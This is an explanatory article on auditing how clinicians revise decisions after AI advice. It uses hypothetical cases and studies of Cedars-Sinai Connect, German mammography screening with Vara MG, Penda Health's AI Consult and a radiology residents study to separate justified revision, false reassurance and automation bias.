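# Auditing how clinicians change their decisions after AI advice

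## What counts as justified revision, reduced uncertainty or inappropriate deference

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a patient, such as a probable diagnosis, a risk score, a warning about a prescription or a suggested treatment. Older systems apply fixed rules, while newer ones use machine learning, including large language models. The newer systems have spread quickly. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 377 health systems and providers in the United States had piloted or adopted generative AI tools by May 2025. When the software only advises, a clinician still makes the decision and signs the order.

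The purpose of auditing decisions made after AI advice is to determine whether clinicians used the advice well. The signed order is the easiest evidence to collect, but it shows little about this because clinicians can arrive at the same order in very different ways.

### Five clinicians and one order

Suppose five doctors in one hospital each treat a patient with a fever and a suspected kidney infection. An AI tool recommends the antibiotic ceftriaxone for each patient, and all five doctors order it.

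Dr. Adeyemi chose ceftriaxone before the recommendation appeared. She was about 70% sure of her choice then and is about 90% sure now.

Dr. Brandt had planned to give gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The tool's message pointed out a high creatinine level that she had missed, a sign that the patient's kidneys were already working poorly. She opened the laboratory results, found the value and changed the drug.

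Dr. Costa had planned to give ciprofloxacin. After he read the advice but before he signed, the laboratory reported that the bacteria in his patient's urine were resistant to ciprofloxacin and susceptible to ceftriaxone.

Dr. Dahl had also planned to give ciprofloxacin. She had already read the whole record, including the allergy list, so she learned nothing new about her patient. She followed the tool, knowing that the hospital had compared its recommendations with later culture results in several hundred similar patients and that it had picked an effective drug more often than the doctors had.

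Dr. Evans had also planned to prescribe ciprofloxacin. He saw the recommendation and switched without opening the record, which listed a severe allergic reaction to a cephalosporin, one of the family of antibiotics that includes ceftriaxone.

A provisional judgment is the diagnosis, reading or plan that a clinician records before seeing the AI advice. A revision is any difference between that judgment and the final decision. Adeyemi made no revision, but the other four did.

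Adeyemi's case counts as uncertainty reduction because her confidence rose after the advice while her decision stayed the same. The rise may or may not be warranted. If the tool recommends ceftriaxone for nearly everyone with a kidney infection, its agreement was almost certain in advance, and her extra 20 percentage points of confidence have no basis. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss the worse case, in which clinician and system agree and both are wrong. They borrow the term "false confirmation" for this and warn that it can strengthen a clinician's belief in a mistake.

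A revision is justified if the patient evidence the clinician consulted supports it, or if the advice is known to be reliable for that kind of case. Brandt's revision qualifies because she checked the creatinine value herself. Checking advice against an independent source, such as the chart, the image or a drug reference, is called verification. Costa's revision also qualifies, but the culture result justified it, and the advice may have contributed nothing. An auditor who saw only that Costa changed his decision after the advice would credit the tool with a change that came from the culture result. The only support for Dahl's revision is the reliability of the advice.

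Inappropriate deference means following AI advice more than its reliability and the available patient evidence justify. Evans deferred inappropriately because the evidence against his order was one click away, so it was available to him even though he never looked at it.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) uses "decision switching" for any change of an initial reading, whether the decision-maker has new information or looks at the same information from another angle. Costa had new information, Brandt looked again at the same information, and Evans had only the AI's advice.

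### Deferring without a new fact about the patient

Dahl is the clinician whose classification is open to dispute, because she changed a treatment plan without learning anything new about her patient. The philosophers Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, give reasons to be uneasy about that. A track record is second-order evidence, meaning evidence about how good a source is, and they consider it a global argument that does not bear on a specific disagreement. In their analogy, a physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion, and the colleague disagrees but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel hold that the physician may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, since the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it.

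This is a strong argument about who is responsible for the decision, but a weaker one against Dahl's belief that the tool was probably right. If the tool has been accurate for similar patients, its advice is more likely to be correct for this patient too, unless something makes her an exception. Dahl had read her record, where such a thing would appear. How far advice of a given accuracy should move a clinician can be calculated from probabilities. Pozzi and colleagues likewise mention Durán and Jongsma's idea of reliability indicators as a way to judge whether a user has good reason to believe a system whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

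The AI's reliability has to be known for the kind of patients the clinician is treating. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a sepsis model already used in hospitals that scored only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. On that scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of sick from well. Rainey and colleagues used a model that had performed well on its laboratory test images of arms and hands but was right on only 12 of the 21 clinical examinations in their study. A developer's accuracy figure would therefore have given Dahl much weaker support than her own hospital's comparison did.

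Evans might defend his decision with the same comparison, but it measured how often the recommended drug works against the infection and did not cover allergies. Because he didn't check for allergies himself, he relied on the advice for more than it was known to be reliable for. This would be true even if his patient's allergy list had been blank.

Clinicians can also defer too little. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access seem to have left good advice unused, at least on those written cases. Sánchez takes the trial as a reason not to assume that an accurate model will help clinicians.

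### Why a good outcome does not justify a revision

A decision can turn out well or badly whether or not the clinician had good grounds for it.

| | Right outcome | Wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | Brandt checks the creatinine and changes the drug; her patient recovers with no further harm to the kidneys. | Dahl follows a tool that picks an effective drug for nine such patients in ten, and hers is the tenth. |
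| **Unsound process** | The allergy entry was an old mistake, and Evans's patient takes ceftriaxone without trouble. | The allergy entry was correct, and Evans's patient has a severe reaction. |

Evans did the same thing in both cells of the bottom row, which differ only in whether an entry he never read was true.

This kind of luck can be common. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, a radiographer who copied the model's answer every time would have been right on 12 of 21 examinations. A radiographer who answered "no pathology" every time without looking would also have been right on 12, because nine of the 21 showed a pathology. An auditor who scored each decision only against the reference standard (the later diagnosis, test result or expert consensus that supplies the right answer) would pass more than half of either radiographer's decisions.

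Kempt and Nagel make the same distinction for human second opinions. When a second physician independently reaches the same diagnosis, the first physician is ordinarily justified in holding that diagnosis, whether or not it is correct.

Outcomes still matter to the audit in aggregate, although one outcome is poor evidence about the decision that preceded it. Dahl's hospital estimated the tool's reliability from several hundred outcomes, and that estimate helps justify her revision.

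### Defer, overrule or ask another doctor

Philosophers have asked a related question about what a clinician should do when she disagrees with the system. Pozzi and colleagues sort the answers into three positions and test them on an invented case. A 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease arrives short of breath, and a scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. PE-TER, a fictional tool that performs about as well as human clinicians and has been in routine use for over five years, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and afraid of bleeding, and the guidelines allow either option.

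The case for deferring to AI rests on its accuracy. Bjerring and Busch, whom Pozzi and colleagues quote, argue that a practitioner who takes seriously her duty to believe what the evidence supports will align her verdict with a system that is better at reaching correct verdicts. Grote and Berens make a milder version of the argument for a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently with similar confidence. Experts' opinions were probably used to train and validate the algorithm, so the dermatologist is in effect one expert disagreeing with several. Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims of superior accuracy in the research literature are often inflated, and that PE-TER lacks some of the information that Parker has, such as the patient's condition at the bedside and the patient's fears. They add that accuracy is a poor guide when the disagreement is about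 which risk to take.

The best argument for letting clinicians overrule AI advice is that they must be able to refuse it if they answer for the harm. The European Union's AI Act accordingly requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems can disregard or reverse the output. Human refusal can also stop some of the system's errors before they reach a patient. But such rules call for overruling "when necessary" without specifying when that is, so a doctor who simply dislikes algorithms can discard a reliable one. Refusing can also burden the clinician. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, she has to document and justify her decision not to take a biopsy, and she faces the consequences if the tool was right. When clinicians let advice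 stand (a non-override), they may therefore be avoiding these burdens as much as expressing any belief in the advice. All five antibiotic orders are non-overrides, so counting overrides would not distinguish between them.

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which another physician must give an opinion if the system contradicts the first physician's initial diagnosis, but no further step is needed if it agrees. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a machine cannot do, and that without this exchange a disagreement is decided in favour of one side but not resolved. Pozzi and colleagues object that a clot in the lung may not leave time for another consultation, and that the new doctor may propose yet another treatment. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, reply to Kempt and Nagel that the burden of proof is symmetrical, so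 a physician who agrees with the system must also justify the decision.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" that combines the two opinions instead of choosing between them. The clinician and the algorithm each assign probabilities to the candidate diagnoses, and the two sets are added and rescaled to sum to one. If the clinician gives a diagnosis 30% and the algorithm gives it 70%, the result is 50%. This gives both opinions equal weight, which is only right if they are equally reliable.

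None of these rules sorts the five doctors correctly. Under a duty to defer, Evans's decision would be acceptable along with Dahl's. A power to overrule doesn't help to judge any of them, since nobody used it. The rule of disagreement would require Brandt to consult a colleague about a creatinine value she had just confirmed, but would require no check on Adeyemi's new confidence. The rules cover what a clinician should do next, while auditors need to know what evidence she had when she acted.

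Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol. They argue that disagreements can come from different evidence, different weights on the same evidence or different values, and that each needs its own response. Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor PE-TER had proposed. That would count as a revision under the definition above, although she neither deferred nor overruled. If she and PE-TER disagree only about whether a clot or a bleed would be worse, no later test result can show that either was right.

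### Automation bias

Inappropriate deference is something a clinician does on one occasion. Automation bias is a tendency to accept automated output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Nobody can establish a tendency from one order, so Evans may have automation bias or may just have had a bad night.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* defines two kinds of error that the bias produces. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, and an error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Evans made an error of commission when he ordered a drug that his patient's record warned against. If the tool normally displays allergy warnings and he took the absence of one as clearance, he also made an error of omission.

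Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine simulated patients. Each case contained one drug that the patient should not have received. In some cases the software gave a correct alert, in some it was switched off, and in others it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time and were told to double-check the alerts against it.

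Without any alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases. Correct alerts cut this to 8.3%, and faulty software raised it to 77.8%. Students withheld the safe drug in 7.4% of cases without alerts and in 64.3% when a false alert flagged it. The participants were students in a simulation where no patient could come to harm, so these rates are weak evidence about experienced prescribers. The 49.1% baseline still matters for any audit, because many of the students who missed a dangerous drug under the faulty software would have missed it with no software at all. An auditor cannot tell from a single omission alone whether the software caused it.

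Practising clinicians make such errors too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious diseases consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted, in a quarter of cases, automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

What makes the bias worse is less clear. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, task complexity and time pressure as factors. Lyell and colleagues found no effect of complexity or interruptions, though they suspect their easy and hard cases were too similar.

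Earlier studies link less checking with more errors of commission, but checking does not always prevent them. Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people opened all the information they needed to see that the automation was wrong and followed it anyway, which the researchers describe as "looking but not seeing". If Evans had opened the record, scrolled past the allergy and signed, a log would still show that he had checked.

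### The events in a full record

To tell the five doctors apart, an auditor needs an interaction log, which is a time-stamped record of what the interface displayed and what the clinician opened, entered and signed. The auditor also needs some information that no interface captures unless somebody asks for it. A full record would contain seven events.

1. The evidence shown to the clinician before the advice. For Brandt this includes the creatinine value she overlooked.
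2. The provisional judgment and the clinician's confidence in it. Only this separates Adeyemi, who had already chosen ceftriaxone, from the four who had not. It has to come before the advice: Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, warn that a physician who sees the system's diagnosis first could work backwards and fit her own to it.
3. Exposure, meaning the display of the advice to the clinician (as distinct from its mere availability in the system), with the exact wording and the model version. Dahl's reason holds only if the hospital tested the version she saw.
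4. The evidence the clinician opened afterwards, and any that arrived in the meantime. Here Brandt's visit to the laboratory results and Costa's culture report would appear, and for Evans there would be nothing.
5. The revision, if there was one, and the clinician's confidence after the advice. Adeyemi made no revision, so her entry would show only the rise from 70% to 90%.
6. The signed order, with its time, so that an auditor can see whether the culture report came before it.
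7. The later outcome, which may arrive days after the order.

Even these events do not show Dahl's reason. Her log could look much like that of a doctor who read the record and then deferred to the tool without knowing anything about its accuracy. Dahl would have to state her reason, and the hospital would have to have the figures to support it.

Hospitals do not usually keep such a record. According to Noori and colleagues, the audit logs of electronic health records time-stamp users' actions but do not capture the use of AI models. MedLog, the logging standard they propose, would fill part of this gap by creating an entry each time a model runs. Each entry has nine fields: a header, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, the model's internal traces, the outputs meant for human readers, the outcomes and any user feedback. The outcomes field can include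 what the clinician did in the health record after viewing the output, but this is optional. No field covers what the clinician thought before the advice appeared, so even with a complete MedLog entry, Adeyemi's order could look as if the tool had changed it.

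## Three services in routine use and what their records show

Hospitals rarely keep records of all seven events, but three services already caring for patients have each kept records of some. Cedars-Sinai Connect is an American online urgent-care clinic where physicians can read an AI system's suggestions during a video visit. In Germany's breast screening programme, software named Vara MG warns radiologists when they have just judged a suspicious-looking mammogram to be normal. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has a tool named AI Consult that comments on what clinicians type into the medical record.

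| | Judgment before the advice | Display of the advice | Decision after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cedars-Sinai Connect** | Not stored | Unknown | Final diagnosis and orders |
| **Vara MG** | The radiologist's first reading | Every warning displayed | Warning accepted or rejected, then any recall and biopsy |
| **AI Consult** | The text in the record when the model ran | Colour of each alert, and acknowledgement of red ones (except in the first weeks) | Final text, with a new alert colour after each change |

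### Cedars-Sinai Connect

A patient who opens the Cedars-Sinai Connect app describes the problem to a chat program, which asks about 25 questions in five minutes. The AI system, developed by K Health, combines the answers with the patient's health record, ranks the possible diagnoses, and suggests prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. The patient then talks by video to a physician, who makes the diagnosis and places the orders.

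Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, began with the 1,023 visits by adults with acute symptoms between 12 June and 14 July 2024. They kept only visits for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental complaints, for which the AI had proved accurate in earlier work. They also excluded 133 visits in which the software gave no advice because it could not determine whether the patient needed an emergency department. Both restrictions make the sample favour cases that suit the AI. Further exclusions left 461 visits.

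For each visit, the researchers compared the AI's initial recommendation with the physician's final decision. They counted the two as concordant only if the diagnosis group, the drug and its dose, the laboratory tests and the referrals all matched, so a single extra test made a visit discordant. The two were concordant in 262 visits, or 56.8%.

Four experienced physicians then rated both sets of decisions on a four-step scale from optimal to potentially harmful. They rated all 199 visits where the two decisions did not match and a random sample of 85 others, and the researchers weighted the results to represent all 461 visits. The raters judged the AI's recommendation optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physician's decision optimal in 67.1%. They gave both the same score in 67.9% of visits, scored the AI higher in 20.8% and scored the physician higher in 11.3%.

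The AI typically did better where a physician had skipped a useful test, for example by prescribing for a recurrent urinary infection without ordering a culture. Physicians did better at avoiding needless trips to the emergency department and at handling patients whose accounts changed. The AI made its recommendation before the video visit. If a patient denied being short of breath in the chat but admitted it on camera, the physician had information that was unavailable to the AI. So when auditors find that the final order differs from the AI's advice, the physician may have been weighing different evidence, as Dr. Costa did when his culture result arrived.

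The quality ratings warrant caution for several reasons. The raters could tell the AI's recommendations from the physicians' decisions by their format. They read transcripts but did not watch the videos, and they needed a third opinion in 114 of the 199 visits without concordance. Nobody followed the patients to see how they fared. K Health paid for the study and runs the clinic in a joint venture with Cedars-Sinai, and its employees took part in the data analysis and the ratings. Zeltzer, of Tel Aviv University, and Pevnick, of Cedars-Sinai, designed the study and led the interpretation with a second Cedars-Sinai physician.

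The largest gap in the record is how many physicians saw the AI's suggestions, which they had to scroll down to view. In Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025), Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, calls this the study's "major uncertainty". The advice was available in all 461 visits, but physicians may have viewed it in most of them or in almost none.

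Some physicians may have read the AI's advice, and Zeltzer and his co-authors argue that this makes their findings a conservative estimate of how much AI could improve care. Physicians who followed good advice would have narrowed the gap between themselves and the AI, so the gap for unaided physicians would be wider. That is reasonable as long as the advice helped more often than it misled. But physicians wouldn't necessarily close the gap if the software showed them the advice directly. In the trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 still scored far below the model alone.

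### Why agreement cannot measure influence

The 56.8% includes cases in which physicians would have made the same decision without the AI, as Dr. Adeyemi did with ceftriaxone, so it is not the rate at which physicians followed the AI.

Let b be the share of visits in which the physician would have agreed with the AI without seeing its advice. In the remaining 1 − b, she would have decided differently. Suppose that a share v of these disagreeing physicians view the advice and that a share s of those who view it switch to the AI's recommendation. If the advice never moves anybody away from agreement, the observed concordance c is

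c = b + (1 − b)vs

and therefore

vs = (c − b) / (1 − b).

The product vs is the share of would-be disagreements that the advice turned into agreements. The Cedars-Sinai data give c = 0.568 but do not measure b, so the values of b used here are illustrative. If b were 0.568, the advice would have changed no decisions. If b were 0.50, vs would be 0.068 / 0.50, or about 0.14, and the advice would have changed the decision in roughly 30 of the 461 visits. If b were 0.40, vs would be 0.168 / 0.60, or 0.28, and the advice would have changed the decision in nearly 80 visits.

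Even if we knew the product vs, very different behaviour could produce the same value. A value of 0.14 could mean that every disagreeing physician read the advice and 14% of them switched, or that only 14% read it and all of them switched. In the second case, those who switched might include people like Dr. Evans, who accept whatever they see.

The assumption that nobody moves away from agreement may also be false. A physician who had agreed with the AI's first-choice diagnosis might see the second one on its list and prefer it. If the advice led 40 physicians to adopt the AI's first choice and another 40 to abandon it, it would have changed 80 decisions and left the concordance unchanged.

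A record of scrolling would help estimate v, although a clinician can scroll past a suggestion without reading it. To estimate b, an auditor needs either a judgment from before the advice, which the German service recorded, or a comparable group of clinicians who never saw any advice, which the Kenyan service had.

### The safety net in German breast screening

In the German programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's screening mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the images with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at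 least one of the two radiologists used the AI system Vara MG.

Before anyone reads the images, the software tags the least suspicious examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also scores every examination for suspiciousness, but hides a high score until the radiologist has made a first reading. If she judges a high-scoring examination unsuspicious, the software shows a warning with the suspicious region marked, which she has to accept or reject. The researchers call this the safety net.

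| Step in the group using Vara MG | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Score above the warning threshold | 3,959 |
| Warning displayed after a reading of "unsuspicious" | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Breast cancer diagnosed | 204 |

The first row counts examinations for which advice was available, and the second counts those in which a radiologist saw it. The difference is 1,726 examinations. By the researchers' definitions, the radiologists using the software had already judged these suspicious, so no warning appeared.

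This record includes the numbers that Cedars-Sinai lacked. The radiologists agreed with the software unprompted in 1,726 of the 3,959 examinations with a high score, so b is 0.44. The software displayed a warning in all the others, so v is 1, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of those 2,233 warnings, so s is 0.48. Agreement after the warnings was therefore 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.48, or about 71%. An auditor who had only the readings after the warnings would see that 71% but could not tell that more than half of the agreement occurred without a warning.

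The value of b is not fully reliable, because the radiologists could see from the worklist that these examinations had no "normal" tag. This was a weak hint, since about 40% of examinations in the group had no such tag. The counts also refer to examinations, and both radiologists used the software for 107,769 women, so one row in the data can represent two people's decisions.

For each of the 1,077 accepted warnings, the sequence shows that a radiologist judged the images unsuspicious, saw the warning and then changed her mind. She was looking at the same images throughout, and no test result was due in between, so the warning probably prompted most of these changes.

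The record does not show why the radiologist changed her decision. She may have looked at the marked region and found a lesion she had overlooked, like Dr. Brandt with the creatinine value. She may have looked, seen nothing and deferred to the software. Or she may have accepted the warning because rejecting it would look bad if the woman later turned out to have cancer. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations with a safety-net warning, 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a warning, and 16 seconds for those tagged normal. This suggests that many radiologists looked again after a warning, though difficult images would take longer anyway.

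Radiologists who accepted a warning without seeing a lesion would not necessarily have been wrong. At least 204 of the 2,233 examinations with a displayed warning (9%) showed a cancer. Accepting a warning only sends the examination to the consensus conference, and about 5% of the examinations that reached the conference across the whole Vara MG group led to a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist who accepted every warning would therefore have sent the conference examinations that were more likely to show cancer than those it usually received. Dr. Dahl had this kind of reason to defer, but radiologists in the study could not have had it at the time, because the 9% figure came from the study itself. They would have had to rely on earlier tests, and the company updated the AI models three times during the study.

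Eisemann and her co-authors write that the 204 cancers would have been missed without the safety net. This is plausible for many of them, but two radiologists read every examination, and a warning counts as accepted whether or not the other radiologist had also missed the cancer.

The comparison between women screened with and without Vara MG offers some support. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while recalling slightly fewer women. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000, nearly the whole difference. However, the comparison was not randomized, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some read the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly because Vara's lacked a synchronized zoom at first. Their habits therefore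 helped determine who saw a warning. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. The author list includes staff of Vara, which makes the software.

Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 warnings. Most screening cancers are found because a woman is recalled and has a biopsy, so the evidence is mostly about accepted warnings. A cancer that was missed when a warning was rejected might not be found until the next screening round, and the researchers plan to look for such cases after two to three years. Until then, an audit of PRAIM can't count the warnings that were wrongly rejected, though it can confirm that some revisions were right. Not all of the 204 confirmed cancers are clear gains, because 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that in some women would never have caused harm.

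The records show less about the effect of the "normal" tags than about that of the warnings. Radiologists did not simply follow the tag, since they sent 8,032 tagged examinations to the conference, and 20 of the women examined had cancer. But they could see the tag before they read the images, and there is no record of what they would have thought without it. Eisemann and her co-authors suggest that the tag may even make good use of automation bias, by discouraging radiologists from recalling healthy women.

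### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then treat the full range of primary-care problems. The first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when the clinician asked for it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes a single button that sent parts of the record to the model with whichever of four prompts the clinician selected.

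Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases from this version, comparing the notes before the advice, the advice itself and the final notes. They rated none of the advice unsafe. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8%. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. If the true rate had also been 7.8% in the cases Penda sampled from, the chance of finding none in 100 would have been about 3 in 10,000. The results probably differ because the reviewers used different standards, which can heavily affect an audit's findings, or because the advice changed between the reviews.

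The same panel found that clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the encounters. In 118 encounters, the final notes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first version. So clinicians did not follow a good deal of sound advice, yet they followed more than half of the harmful recommendations. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a follow-up review found no resulting harm to patients.

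The second version, from January 2025, no longer needs a request, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis and medications) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, after which she can change the plan or keep it. If she changes it, the model runs again on the new text. Penda stores the text sent in each call, the colour returned and the final record.

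Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool between 30 January and 18 April 2025, and the study compared nearly 40,000 visits from that period. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", where it called the model and logged the colours but displayed nothing. The shadow group shows how often clinicians change a flagged plan without having seen the flag.

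Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last call in at least one category returned a red alert, and called these visits "left in red". At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so displaying the alerts made almost no difference. Penda then appointed peer champions, coached clinicians individually and sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and their rank among colleagues. The rate fell to 20% in the group with access and stayed at 40% in the shadow group.

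In the shadow group, 45–50% of visits started red but only 40% ended red. Some red alerts must therefore have cleared without anyone seeing them, presumably because the clinician was still filling in the record. An auditor who credited the tool with every alert that later turned yellow or green would also credit it with changes like these.

The share of visits that started red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access. Korom and his co-authors infer that these clinicians had learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. They may also have learned to write notes that the model is less likely to flag. Either way, advice about earlier patients had already shaped the clinicians' first entries for later ones, so after a few weeks of use, a provisional judgment no longer shows what the clinician would have done without the tool.

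To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. After the coaching began, clinicians with access made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in investigations, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. For treatment, that is about one error avoided in every 14 visits. In the first month, when clinicians had the alerts but no coaching, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could have been due to chance. Among patients reached eight days after their visit, 3.8% in the group with access said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could also be due to chance.

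The raters judged what clinicians had written, which makes it hard to separate better care from better notes. For example, a missing temperature triggers a red alert, which clears once the clinician enters a temperature, whether she has just taken it or had taken it earlier and forgotten to type it in. Clinicians with access to the AI also wrote longer notes, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, where more detailed notes are hardest to distinguish from more thorough work. The raters agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

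Comparing the text before and after an alert shows that the plan changed, and comparing the two groups shows that alerts and coaching together caused more plans to change. Neither comparison shows why any particular plan changed. A clinician who deletes an antibiotic after a red alert may have reconsidered the symptoms, or may want a better rank next week, since the ranking rewarded acting on alerts whether or not they were right. When the last alert about treatment was red, the raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits, so in about a third they judged that the clinician who left the plan alone had made no error. When the last alert was green, they found a treatment error in 34% of visits.

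The order of entries in the record can also mislead. Some clinicians wrote up their visits late, so a patient might already have gone to collect the medicines by the time an alert appeared. In those cases, a plan that looks provisional in the log had already been carried out, and a clinician who ignored the alert may have received it too late to act on it. Penda coached its staff to type their notes during the visit instead.

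An infant who died during the study had come to a clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model returned several red alerts that recommended oxygen and another check of the breathing. Korom and his colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements and they did not always appear on the screen. Without a record of exposure, an auditor cannot tell whether the clinician rejected the advice or never received it.

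Sometimes the clinician can supply what the records leave out. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. She heard a murmur through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If the alert made her listen, she changed her plan on evidence she had gathered herself, as Dr. Brandt did. A log would show the alert and then the referral, but not that she had listened to the child's chest in between.

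### A randomized trial and 1,000 red alerts

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the second version of AI Consult, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favoured the tool, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no effect. These results make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

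NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from one of the institutions involved, emphasizes better decisions. The evidence for this is a review of notes from 2,000 encounters, in which experts more often found an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinical officer had the tool. Measures that depended less on the quality of the notes did not improve. Among feverish patients, for example, clinical officers with the tool used antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases and those without it in 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

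For an audit of revisions, the most useful part of the trial is a review of 1,000 red alerts. An expert panel rated the advice in each one, recorded whether the clinician had followed it and judged whether that decision was justified. The panel considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The counts in the trial's diagram of these alerts match its published totals if they divide as follows:

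| Clinician's response to the alert | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it in part | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 |

Of the 716 decisions that the panel considered unjustified, 701 came from clinicians who had followed the advice only in part or not at all. On this evidence, the clinical officers usually erred by deferring too little. However, only 42 of the 1,000 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, so clinicians had few opportunities to defer inappropriately, and a rate based on so few cases would be very uncertain. The result therefore does not necessarily conflict with the earlier panel's finding that clinicians took up more than half of the harmful recommendations.

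The panel also had to judge from the record, and in most cases the advice was good. A clinical officer who accepted a good recommendation would probably be counted among the 180 justified decisions, whether they had re-examined the patient first or accepted it without thinking. The record can also hide the reasons of the 214 whom the panel faulted for not following the advice. A clinician who ignored an alert because the pharmacy had run out of the recommended drug, but didn't write that down, would look the same as one who dismissed the pop-up without reading it. Several of Penda's clinicians had asked for the tool to take account of which drugs were available locally.

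## Mammography residents who gave a reason for each change

The German and Kenyan records show that clinicians changed their decisions after a warning, but not why. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiology residents in Craiova, Romania, to give a reason for each change.

The ten residents had three to twelve months of experience in breast imaging. Each read the same 112 mammography examinations twice. The examinations covered 223 breasts, so the residents produced 2,230 readings in each round. In the first round, they had no AI advice and gave each breast a diagnostic category and a confidence score from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they saw the images again with the AI's output and their own earlier category and score, either of which they could change. Anyone who made a change had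 to choose one of three reasons: the AI had highlighted an overlooked finding, the resident trusted the AI over the initial judgment, or other/unclear.

The AI system, BreastView, comes from the French company Gleamer. For each breast, it reports no findings or low, medium or high suspicion, and it marks suspicious areas. It analysed only the ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, while the residents also had tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices and can reveal lesions that overlapping tissue hides on an ordinary mammogram.

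### The BI-RADS categories

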